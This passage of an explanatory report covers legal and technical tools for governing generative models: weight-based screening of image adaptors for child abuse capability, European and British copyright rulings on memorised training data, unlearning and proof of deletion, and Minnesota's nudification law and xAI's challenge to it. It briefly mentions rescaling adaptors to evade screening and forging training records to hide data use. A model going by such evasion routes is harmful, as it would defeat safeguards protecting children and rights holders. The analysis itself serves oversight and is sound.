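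There is also no labelled set of base models to train the classifier on. For adaptors, the researchers had dozens of harmful examples and about a thousand others, all attached to the same few base models. To judge base models in the same way, they would need many known to have the capability and many known to lack it, and nobody can sort models into those groups without the tests that the law forbids. Another limitation is that the models are given noise without a prompt, so the signals show how a model behaves when nobody asks for anything in particular, while an offender would ask for something specific. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether probing can assess a pretrained model on its own.

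The method may also miss some harmful uses of adaptors. People can load several adaptors at once or merge models, and two files that each look harmless may produce abuse images together. The researchers exclude such combinations from their definition. They also tested only one form of deliberate evasion, the rescaling described above, and ask anyone who discovers another to report it to them privately before publishing.

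A pass therefore shows that an adaptor doesn't resemble the known harmful ones. This helps a platform decide what to host, but it can't show that a capability is absent, and it would give Pellam no evidence about its own model. The second purpose in the British Act is more relevant to testing Pellam's model because it lets an authorised tester try to produce the images.

### Screening adaptors without running them

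*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs less computation and never runs the model. The researchers, from AISI, first collected the descriptions of 63,288 image adaptors on a large hosting site. Only 21 per cent of the adaptors had a detailed training record, and uploaders can falsify descriptions. A platform therefore needs some way to examine the file itself.

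In the simplest case, an adaptor changes a layer's weights by

Δ*W* = γ · *w* · *a*ᵀ.

Here *a* is the cue that activates the adaptor, such as a particular word in the prompt, *w* is the direction in which the adaptor pushes the layer's output, and γ is the strength of the push. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, recovers *w* up to its sign. Rescaling the adaptor changes γ, and picking a new trigger word changes *a*, but *w* has to stay roughly the same for the adaptor to keep drawing its subject. Real adaptors contain several such pushes, so Africa and colleagues take the strongest from each layer and train a classifier on those.

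In place of CSAM adaptors, the researchers trained 300 lawful ones on AI-generated faces of adults, youths and children. The classifier separated the three age groups almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. On a wider set of 957 adaptors covering faces, birds, scenes and other subjects, it did about as well as Gaussian probing. It couldn't identify the training settings, which suggests that it was detecting the subject.

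The substitute is also the main weakness, because the classifier detects only that an adaptor draws children and would also flag one that a parent trained on family photographs to make birthday cards. To find abuse, a platform would need to combine the age signal with a sign of sexual content, and Africa and colleagues have not shown that this works on real CSAM adaptors. *Evaluation without Generation* did test on real ones, but very few research groups could obtain the same access.

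### What developers and platforms would have to provide

The British defence protects testers from prosecution but gives them no right to demand a model. If Pellam hosts its model, it decides whether testers can switch off the filters and test the model alone rather than the whole product. If Pellam plans to publish the weights, the results can affect the release only if it gives testers the weights beforehand. After publication, anyone can download them without asking Pellam, including authorised testers.

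Gaussian probing requires the adaptor, the weights of the matching base model and a graphics processor, while Africa and colleagues' method requires only the adaptor and very little computing power. Sites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face already have these resources, but they would also need a trained classifier. For Gaussian probing, that means working with an organisation that can lawfully hold CSAM adaptors. CivitAI already uses a form of concept erasure to stop its own image generator from producing CSAM, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues, but it relies on reports from users and outsiders to find harmful uploaded models.

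British law will give platforms a mixed incentive to screen uploads. The new Act makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years, to make, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. This includes electronic information, so the offence clearly covers a LoRA adaptor, whereas the EU ban on AI "systems" may not. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it applies, a platform that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. A platform that never screens is therefore less likely to learn something that would oblige it to act. If it does screen, a court may have to decide whether a flag that is usually wrong counts as knowledge. A duty to screen uploads would remove the advantage of not screening.

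AISI and Thorn have published a voluntary protocol that asks both developers and hosting platforms to take steps against misuse. AISI warns that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open models that people run on their own computers. Screening by platforms would catch some of the adaptors that modify those models for abuse. But offenders also trade adaptors privately, and the police would have to find a copy before anyone could test it.

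## Copyright and data-protection claims on model weights

Once the new British offence is in force, it will be illegal to possess a LoRA adaptor made for abuse, whatever its owner does with it. Copyright owners want civil courts to treat weights that contain their work similarly. If a model's weights hold a copy of a song or photograph, storing or distributing the weights may infringe copyright even if nobody prompts the model, and an output filter cannot prevent that infringement. If the weights hold no copy, the copyright owner can object only to how the developer obtained and used the training data, or to what the model produces.

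Courts in London and Munich ruled on this question within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite results. Both had to consider memorisation, in which the weights store training material that the model can then reproduce closely.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos" and the children's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". ChatGPT returned them, sometimes exactly and sometimes slightly altered (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, 2025). GEMA sued two companies in the OpenAI group.

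OpenAI answered that its models contain patterns learned from all the training data, not copies of particular texts, and that users are responsible for the output their prompts produce. It also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them by computer. Rights owners can opt out of that exception, and GEMA had declared that it was opting out.

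The court rejected all of these defences. It tested for a reproduction by asking whether the lyrics were physically fixed in the model and whether people could perceive them, at least indirectly. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The chatbot reproduced the lyrics in response to prompts as simple as a request for a song's refrain, and the court thought the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It concluded that the weights contained the lyrics and that the chatbot made them perceptible. The court found it irrelevant that the model holds probabilities rather than text, and it didn't require GEMA to identify which weights held a song.

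Simple arithmetic supports the court's rejection of coincidence as an explanation. Suppose a model that has never seen a song has a 90% chance of guessing each next word correctly, which is generous even for a pop lyric. Its chance of getting 100 words in a row right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. At 50% per word, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that all the evidence concerned ChatGPT's outputs, and that the court merely assumed what they revealed about the weights. A chatbot that searches the web could return a lyric that its weights don't contain, so a tester has to rule out web search first. After that, a long exact match almost certainly came from the weights. Okoń reports in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most scholars, in Germany and elsewhere, regard memorisation as reproduction, but that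 a minority disagrees on this legal point, arguing that nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters.

Commentators describe the ruling on the mining exception in two ways. Meese reads it as protecting only the assembly of training data, such as converting web pages into machine-readable text, and not the training that follows. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes passages that support a narrower reading. In them, the court accepts that a developer may convert information such as grammar rules and common terms into model parameters, but holds that absorbing an entire lyric goes beyond analysis. Under this reading, a developer that can show its model has memorised nothing may still benefit from the exception, whereas under Meese's, such proof wouldn't help.

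### What the Munich order requires

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in the model and in its outputs. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment. OpenAI must also disclose how extensively it reproduced the lyrics and how much revenue it earned from them, and pay damages to be set in later proceedings. The court dismissed only a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

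An output filter would satisfy only the part of the order about outputs. According to the same summary, the order also forbids OpenAI from storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could comply by retraining without the lyrics, editing them out of the model or obtaining a licence. Perhaps it could instead keep the weights on servers abroad and filter what German users see. A company that publishes its weights can't do that, because everyone in Germany who downloads them makes another copy there.

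The Munich court didn't have to decide whether a model still contains a lyric that no ordinary prompt brings back, but editing the lyrics out would raise that question. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, retraining a model on some of its "unlearned" facts brought back most of the others. If an edited model recovered "Atemlos" after someone fine-tuned it on different songs, the lyric must have still been in the weights after the edit. By the court's reasoning, its presence there might count as reproduction, although retrieving it would have taken the user much more effort than it took GEMA.

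Liability for outputs already depends partly on how much effort it takes to extract the text. In GEMA v OpenAI, the court held OpenAI liable because GEMA's prompts were simple, but accepted that control could pass to a user who deliberately "provoked" an infringing answer. A developer therefore has a better defence if only elaborate prompting produces the text.

### Photographs in London

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Part of Getty's case failed because the training took place outside the United Kingdom (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). But British law also forbids importing or dealing in an infringing copy made abroad, so Getty argued that the model itself was such a copy.

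The High Court agreed with Getty that a copy can exist in an intangible medium such as cloud storage, but ruled that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy. In an earlier case, a judge had treated a computer memory chip as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. The judge in Getty's case concluded that the weights of Stable Diffusion had never held any of Getty's photographs.

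She relied on expert evidence that such models learn statistical patterns and don't store their training pictures. The dataset, LAION-5B, takes up about 220 terabytes, some 64,000 times as much as the model's 3.44 gigabytes of weights. It contains more than five billion pictures, so the weights have less than one byte for each. The model therefore can't hold all the pictures, but this calculation doesn't rule out that it holds a few. A hundred pictures compressed to 100 kilobytes each would need only 0.3 per cent of the space. A song lyric takes a few kilobytes, so the same calculation would not have helped OpenAI in Munich.

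In Getty's case over Stable Diffusion, the judge accepted that models can memorise material that recurs very often in the training data, such as watermarks. But Getty had neither claimed nor proved that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of the photographs in the case. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, Getty won a limited claim for trade mark infringement because its watermark appeared in some generated pictures. It adds that the court held the provider responsible rather than the users.

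Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The High Court ruling did not decide whether training a model in the United Kingdom on copyrighted works would infringe copyright.

### How far the courts disagree

Taylor Wessing considers the two courts' approaches comparable and attributes the different results mainly to evidence. GEMA got the model to output the lyrics, while Getty had no equivalent evidence for its photographs. That seems largely right. If a photographer could get his own portrait of Marlowe back from Pellam's model by typing a short caption, he would have the evidence that Getty lacked. A British judge might still be reluctant to call a set of statistical patterns a copy.

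A later Munich ruling makes the disagreement look deeper. GEMA also sued Suno, an American music-generation company, over six compositions, and in July 2026 the court ordered Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The court again found that the model had memorised the works, and compared the weights to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores images or audio in compressed and slightly degraded form. The comparison fits songs that the model can reproduce, but it would be misleading for most of the training data, because an MP3 player can reproduce every song in its files, while a model reproduces very few of the works it learned from.

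The court treated offering the model to users as a separate infringement. This matters for release because it suggests that a company could infringe by making a model available, before any user has asked it for a song.

The American case Kadrey v. Meta shows how a developer can use test results in its defence. Several authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had fine-tuned the models to stop them from reproducing memorised text, and even with adversarial prompts, an expert witness couldn't get any of them to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the books. The court treated this as evidence about harm to the market for the books and didn't consider whether the weights were copies.

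| Case | Works | What testers got out | Ruling on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI (Munich, 2025) | Nine song lyrics | Lyrics, largely word for word, with simple prompts | They contain copies |
| Getty v Stability AI (London, 2025) | Photographs | No evidence of any photograph in the case | They contain no copies |
| Kadrey v Meta (California, 2025) | Books | At most 50 words and punctuation marks | None |
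| GEMA v Suno (Munich, 2026) | Six compositions | Recognisable music | They contain copies |

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) could settle the matter for the EU, but may not do so soon. The Munich court declined to refer OpenAI's case to the CJEU, partly because a Hungarian case about Google's Gemini chatbot was already pending there. In the Hungarian case, the website owner Like Company complains that Gemini reused its news articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) recommends that the judges refuse to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

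Szpunar addresses the training questions anyway, but warns that some of his views are provisional. He thinks training involves copying, but that the mining exception generally permits it unless the owner has opted out, as Rijo explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026). GEMA had declared an opt-out, so the CJEU could adopt that view without necessarily helping OpenAI.

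The rest of the Hungarian case concerns articles that Gemini fetches from the web while answering a question. Szpunar thinks an answer can infringe if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or a block on bots, or if the answer follows the article so closely that a reader no longer needs the original. Removing material from the weights would not prevent such infringement, because the chatbot fetches the article from the web each time.

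### Removing memorised works before release

The Munich rulings give a developer that wants to store or offer a model in Germany good reason to find and remove memorised works first, or to license them. They don't require anyone to check for such works, but they make the developer liable if a rights owner later extracts one, so the rights owner does the testing, usually after release. The London ruling gives a developer no comparable reason to remove anything unless someone can show that the weights contain, or once contained, a copy.

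No developer can test for every song, and neither court said how much of a work a model must reproduce to count as containing a copy. In practice, a developer can remove repeated copies from the training data, since models are more likely to memorise works that appear in it often. The developer could then prompt the trained model for works that rights owners have listed. This test is fairly easy to score for lyrics, because software can count matching words. Marlowe's photographer has a harder task, because a generated portrait may resemble his in pose and lighting without being a copy.

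The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, deals with model outputs. Signing the code is voluntary and helps providers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service. For open-source models, they need only alert users to that prohibition in the model's documentation.

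The code sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require signatories to remove anything from the weights. A hosted model with a good filter could therefore satisfy this part of the code and still infringe copyright under the Munich court's reasoning. An open-weight developer can't rely on a filter as the technical safeguard, so it would have to prevent memorisation in training or change the finished weights.

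### Orders to destroy models

A court or regulator that finds a model's weights tainted may order the developer to destroy them. Bogen and colleagues call this "model destruction" in copyright cases and "algorithmic disgorgement" elsewhere. American copyright law already allows courts to order the destruction of infringing articles.

The best-known precedents come from the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, agreed to delete face-recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures. The commission obtained similar orders against the company behind a weight-loss app for children in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

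These orders required companies to destroy the model because a company that deletes unlawfully obtained photographs but keeps the model trained on them keeps most of the benefit. Destroying the model removes that benefit without anyone having to work out what the model learned from which photograph. This remedy is much harsher for a general model, where the unlawful material may be a tiny part of the training data. An order to destroy ChatGPT's models over nine lyrics would be far out of proportion to the harm.

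Recent copyright settlements have been milder. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The agreement requires it to destroy the downloaded files, but not the models it trained. The judge had already found the training to be fair use, so the authors had little prospect of winning an order to destroy the models. Under Warner Music's settlement with Suno, announced in November 2025, Suno will retire its existing models after it launches new ones trained on licensed music. Retiring a model stops customers from using it, but doesn't necessarily delete the weights.

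### Taking Mickey Mouse out of a model

A court might order a developer to remove only the infringing material from a model, as an option between destroying the model and leaving it alone. Bogen and colleagues argue that this remedy would often disappoint the person who asked for it.

1. A developer can't locate Mickey in the weights and delete him. It can delete pictures from the training data and train a new model, or try to approximate the result.
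2. To delete the pictures, someone has to decide which ones count, and Mickey also appears on T-shirts and in holiday snaps.
3. A model trained without the listed pictures may still draw Mickey, because it can generalise from what it learned elsewhere.
4. Suppressing pictures of Mickey in the outputs leaves the influence of the training pictures in the weights, and any filter that blocks him has to recognise him.
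5. Neither approach can tell an infringing Mickey from a lawful one. Copyright permits some parodies, and courts decide whether two works are too similar by a judgment that nobody has turned into a formula.

Deleting data doesn't guarantee anything about a model's outputs, and the data remains if a developer only controls the outputs. A developer therefore can't comply with a law that requires one by doing the other.

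Bogen and colleagues support the third premise with CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed official pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model drew a recognisable version when prompted with his name. However, the data did include personal photographs in which he appears, for instance from Disney World, so the example is better evidence for the second premise, that the list of pictures to remove was too short. A developer that had also found and removed the holiday photographs might have had more success.

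But the third premise doesn't depend on that example. The image model in Rajan and colleagues' experiment generated thick versions of digits that appeared only in thin strokes in its training data. Similarly, a user could describe a black mouse with round ears, red shorts and white gloves to a model that was never trained on images of Mickey Mouse, and get something close to him.

The argument is much weaker for song lyrics. A user can't describe "Atemlos" to a model without supplying the words, and a model that has never seen them will almost certainly not write them by chance. Removing every copy from the training data should therefore work for exact text, provided the developer can find them all. Characters, styles and faces are much harder to remove because people can recognise them in new pictures that copy no particular original.

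Retraining also provides limited evidence of whether particular works caused a resemblance. If Disney sues over a generated picture of a mouse, the developer might retrain the model without Disney's pictures, get a similar mouse, and argue that Disney's pictures didn't cause the resemblance. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because fans' drawings and other derivative works may have remained in the training data and passed the resemblance on. A different mouse wouldn't prove Disney's case either, since even two models trained on identical data can answer the same prompt differently.

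Bogen and colleagues also warn that either approach may damage the model's knowledge of other, non-infringing cartoon mice, the same spillover that concept erasure causes.

### What counts as unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that language-model researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would prevent some of this confusion by reserving it for methods whose result matches a model retrained without the data. They would describe other methods by what they do, such as making a particular answer less likely, scrambling the model's internal signals on a topic, replacing one fact with another, training the model to refuse or filtering its output.

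The main concern is how researchers measure success. Many tests prompt the model about the material it should have forgotten and measure how closely its answers match the original text. Researchers treat a lower score as better forgetting. But a model retrained without a certain novel might still guess part of the plot from the title and score, say, 0.3 out of 1, while a model that refuses to discuss the novel would score zero. The refusing model would rank higher on these tests, although it behaves less like a model that never saw the book.

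Yoon and colleagues examined four leading benchmarks. TOFU compares the edited model with a retrained one, but several later papers used it without that comparison. MUSE makes the comparison when measuring privacy leaks but not when measuring memorised text. RWKU uses no retrained model. WMDP, whose biology questions were used in several of the filtering experiments, measures whether a capability has declined, so its scores can't show whether particular documents still influence a model.

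Like fine-tuning, quantisation can bring back supposedly forgotten material, according to findings cited by Yoon and colleagues. Quantisation stores the weights with less numerical precision to save memory. Owners of open-weight models do this routinely, so a removal that doesn't survive it would be of little use in an open release.

A model can also keep a skill after it stops reproducing the material that taught it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and is later ordered to make it unlearn them. The company makes the model fail on those particular problems. If the model can still solve similar problems because it trained on the solutions, the company still benefits from them. A test for memorised text would not detect this. The Federal Trade Commission's orders avoided the problem by requiring companies to destroy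 the whole model.

Marino and colleagues, who use the term "unlearning" more broadly, argued in 2025 that it could help companies comply with the AI Act. Many of the Act's duties concern how a system behaves, so a developer might use unlearning to reduce bias, undo the effect of corrupted training data or prevent harmful outputs. For these purposes, it doesn't matter much whether the result matches a retrained model. But they concede that current methods fall short for many of these uses, and call for research to close the gaps.

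The two positions are compatible if each law specifies whether it covers a model's outputs or the effect of particular data on the model. An edit that reliably changes what a model produces might satisfy a rule about outputs, but it wouldn't satisfy a rule that a developer must eliminate the effect of certain data. A regulator that required "unlearning" as a release condition without defining it would let developers choose whichever meaning was easier to meet.

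### Requests to delete personal data

Data-protection law raises the same problem for information about people. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Photographs of Marlowe are personal data, so she could ask Pellam to delete them from its training collection, whether or not she has a claim over the commercial use of her face. Researchers often assume that the right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues say this is very much up for debate.

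The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model is not automatically anonymous just because it contains only numbers. To show that a model is anonymous, its developer must show that the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it, directly or through prompts, is insignificant given the means people are reasonably likely to use. Regulators must judge this case by case. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators can impose remedies up to and including erasure of the model.

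The Board's test resembles the Munich court's, since both depend on what someone can extract from the weights. But it demands more of the developer, which has to provide evidence that extraction is unlikely, whereas in the Munich case GEMA had to provide evidence that extraction was possible.

The right remedy depends on what the person objects to. If Marlowe objects that Pellam used her photographs without permission, deleting them and retraining may be enough, even if the new model can still draw someone like her. If she objects to what the model reveals, deletion may not help. Bogen and colleagues describe a model trained on data about many people similar to a given person. The model might correctly infer an illness from that person's address and a few other details, even though its developer had deleted every record about them.

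Courts have sometimes accepted suppression as a remedy. In 2019 the CJEU ruled that Google had to remove certain links from search results in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. Suppression is also much faster than retraining, which matters because privacy laws often set deadlines. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. Few companies could retrain a large model for each request in that time, though they could handle many requests in one retraining run.

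### Proving that data are gone

If Pellam tells the photographer that it has retrained its model without his portraits, he can't confirm this by inspecting the weights. For example, a very small model might have a single weight, which training sets to the average brightness of the training pictures. Training on three pictures with brightness 2, 4 and 6 gives a weight of 4. Training on only the pictures with brightness 2 and 6 also gives 4, so nobody can tell from the weight whether the other picture was used.

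Something similar can happen in the real neural networks that Thudi and colleagues studied, because training adjusts the weights using averages over small batches of examples, and different batches can have almost the same effect. A dishonest developer could therefore keep the original model and write a false training record that replaces the disputed pictures with harmless ones but still appears to account for the weights.

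Tests of a model's responses give partial evidence. In a membership inference test, software estimates whether a particular picture was in the training data, for instance by checking if the model predicts it unusually well. If the model handles the photographer's portraits no differently from portraits that were certainly not in its training data, his pictures probably have little influence on it. But the test can be wrong, because a model may do well on a portrait after learning from similar ones, or show no sign of a picture that it did learn from. The MUSE benchmark deals with this by comparing the edited model with a retrained one, but a developer that had already retrained its model would not need to edit the old one.

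Evidence of copying is much easier to obtain than evidence of deletion. GEMA needed a few short prompts to convince a court that the lyrics were in the model. To show that it had removed them, OpenAI would have to explain how and let someone check.

An auditor could instead check the training procedure. Before training, Pellam could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of training files, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. During training, it would save copies of the weights at intervals. An auditor could later confirm that the list matched the fingerprint and didn't include the portraits, then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they led from one saved copy to the next. The auditor would have to allow for small numerical differences between computers, and would need to be sure that Pellam hadn't used other files in the stretches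 nobody repeated.

The Federal Trade Commission used a simpler method with Everalbum, requiring the company to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A sworn statement gives a company a strong reason to be truthful, but it doesn't let anyone else check the deletion. A release condition would require developers to start keeping verifiable records before training, because a record that Pellam assembled after the photographer complained could be one of the false records that Thudi and colleagues describe.

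## Likeness claims and the Minnesota nudification law

Marlowe's photographer may have a copyright claim against Pellam, but Marlowe usually doesn't, because copyright in a portrait normally belongs to whoever took it. Her complaint is about her likeness, meaning her face, voice and other features people recognise her by. Many American states let people sue over the commercial use of their likeness under a "right of publicity", and newer laws specifically cover AI fakes.

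A likeness claim doesn't require anyone to have copied a work. In 1988 a US appeals court ruled that the singer Bette Midler could go to trial over a Ford advertisement in which another singer imitated her voice. The advertising agency had permission to use the song and had copied none of Midler's recordings. A model can likewise produce a convincing fake of Marlowe even if its weights contain no photograph of her, so the Munich tests for memorised lyrics wouldn't help her.

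### Why erasing a name doesn't protect a face

Suppose Pellam uses UCE to give "Ida Marlowe" the same effect as "a person", while preserving the model's response to other words. A stranger then uploads a photograph of Marlowe at a film premiere and types "remove the dress". The edit did not target any of those words, and the model takes her face from the photograph, so it responds much as it did before.

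A more destructive method wouldn't solve this. Even if Pellam removed every trace of Marlowe from the weights, the model could still edit photos of her, because a photo editor has to work on people it wasn't trained on. Customers expect it to keep the face when it changes the background or the clothes. To stop the model from copying Marlowe's face from one picture to another, Pellam would have to damage its ability to do that for everyone. Voice-cloning models raise the same difficulty, since they can imitate a speaker from a short recording.

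Pellam could use a face-recognition filter to reject uploads that show her, but it would have to keep a biometric record of her face, and the filter would protect only people who had registered. The victims who testified to Minnesota's legislature in February 2026 were not celebrities, so nobody would have put them on a list of names to erase. One said that a friend of 20 years had used a family photo from her private Facebook account to make pornographic videos and images, and had done the same to more than 80 other women, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

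Removing the ability to draw naked bodies would protect all of them. To test such a removal, Pellam would need photographs of consenting adults and a range of requests to undress them, because prompts containing names would not test whether the model can undress someone in a photograph.

### What House File 1606 forbids

Minnesota's House File 1606 regulates the undressing, or "nudification", of any person in an image or video. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted on it opposed it, and the governor signed it on 7 May 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, application, program or other service from letting users nudify an image or video with it, or from doing so on a user's behalf. It also prohibits anyone from advertising a service that does this.

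Nudifying a picture means altering or generating it to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that an original picture did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. Someone can be identifiable from the image itself or from personal information displayed with it.

The act takes its definition of "intimate part" from another Minnesota statute. It covers the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being", as quoted in Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. This is broader than the EU definition, which covers breasts only when they are female and exposed, and leaves out inner thighs. A realistic picture altered to remove a man's shirt, or to change a woman's trousers into running shorts, could therefore break the Minnesota law.

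The text has no exception for consent and no defence for providers that use safeguards, and it doesn't require the provider to know what a user is doing. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) called this "basically strict liability", meaning that a provider can be liable even if it tried to prevent the picture from being made.

The act exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in shaping the output. The exemption protects conventional photo-editing software, in which a person must paint or assemble a convincing nude by hand. It probably doesn't protect an AI tool that generates one from a short text prompt.

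A person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal costs, and can ask for an injunction. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

### What compliance would take

Suppose Pellam's filters stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to undress someone in an image, and users in Minnesota make 20,000 attempts in a month. Twenty succeed, so Pellam could face up to $10 million in penalties for that month. Minnesota doesn't excuse those violations, however good the filters are. The same failure rate might be acceptable under the EU's ban, which allows adequate safeguards as a defense.

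Removing nudity from the weights wouldn't guarantee compliance either. A model that has never learned to draw genitals or nipples can still put a person in swimwear and show their inner thighs, which are on Minnesota's list. To remove everything on that list, Pellam would have to erase much of the human body, as the erasure method SalUn accidentally did in part. The model would then be of little use for sport, fashion or medicine.

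The law is also unclear about pictures made from text alone. It compares the result with "an original unaltered image", which plainly describes an uploaded photograph. If someone types only Marlowe's name, a court would have to decide which picture is the original. Because the act covers generated images as well as altered ones, the court could choose any real photograph in which she is clothed, but the act doesn't say that such a photograph counts.

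Pellam doesn't control a copy of an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer, so it could argue that it no longer "owns or controls" the service. But the act forbids letting a user "download" software to nudify someone, so a court might hold Pellam responsible for publishing the model.

Pellam might also argue that installing a model takes technical skill. *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), the legislature's non-partisan summary, describes the exemption as applying to a human creator "directing and controlling the output", which installing software doesn't do. A person who trains a LoRA adaptor to restore nudity has a better claim to have used such skill, but anyone who uses the adaptor afterwards only has to load the file.

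### The sequence of xAI's challenge

xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, five days before the law was due to take effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the court filings up to the appeal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July | xAI sues |
| 29 July | xAI asks for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction |
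| 31 July | Judge Donovan Frank refuses the restraining order |
| 1 August | The law takes effect |
| 4 September | Frank refuses the preliminary injunction, and xAI gives notice of appeal |
| By 9 September | Frank refuses to suspend enforcement during the appeal |
| 2 October | The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit suspends enforcement during the appeal |

Frank's two-page *Order* (2026) refused the restraining order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested that it faced no immediate harm.

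The judge's September ruling used similar reasoning. He wrote that "if xAI genuinely feared irreparable harm", it would have acted sooner, as quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He found that the balance of harms and the public interest strongly favoured the state, since xAI didn't dispute that Minnesota had an interest in curbing these images. He left open the constitutional questions, which he called complex, but expected to consider them soon because the state had asked him to dismiss the case.

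xAI had already changed its product by then. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and added location controls. It also reported an increase of more than 10 per cent in its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota. These measures are suppression, and only a company that hosts its model can apply them state by state.

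The October order put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) explains. The judges did not find the law unconstitutional, although some reports described the order as blocking the law, which could suggest that they had. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so readers can't tell from it which of xAI's arguments persuaded the judges.

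The order may be narrower than headlines suggest. xAI originally asked the court to stop the attorney general from enforcing the law against xAI. If the appeals court granted only that request, the attorney general can still enforce the law against other companies. An injunction against the attorney general also wouldn't ordinarily prevent a victim from suing.

### The arguments over free speech

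The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling aim in the least restrictive way. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law, which must only serve an important aim without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

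xAI argues that the Minnesota law restricts content because its application depends on what a picture shows. Minnesota replies that the law regulates a tool. On its account, Grok's users may be speaking when they make pictures, but xAI isn't speaking when it supplies the software. The state adds that xAI can't rely on its users' rights, because the company's own rules forbid them to nudify real people.

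The state's argument about tools is only partly convincing. Deciding whether Grok has broken the law requires looking at the body parts in the picture, so it's hard to call the law content-neutral. The argument about users' rights is stronger for genuine nudification, which xAI also bans, than for the images of shirtless men and swimwear that xAI says the law also covers.

The two sides disagree most about the law's breadth. xAI cites a generated picture of Illinois governor JB Pritzker and former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. Minnesota answers that the law covers only pictures realistic enough to deceive a reasonable person, which excludes parody, and that artists can still make satire with tools such as Photoshop. But a picture can be an obvious joke even when the bodies in it look completely real. The legal test is whether people would believe that the chest is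 Pritzker's, not that he became a sumo wrestler.

Minnesota treats consent the same way. An adult who wants an ordinary nude picture of herself can take one with a camera, so the ban may remove only one way of making it. But a camera can't make every picture that a consenting adult might want, such as an artist's self-portrait as a marble statue come to life.

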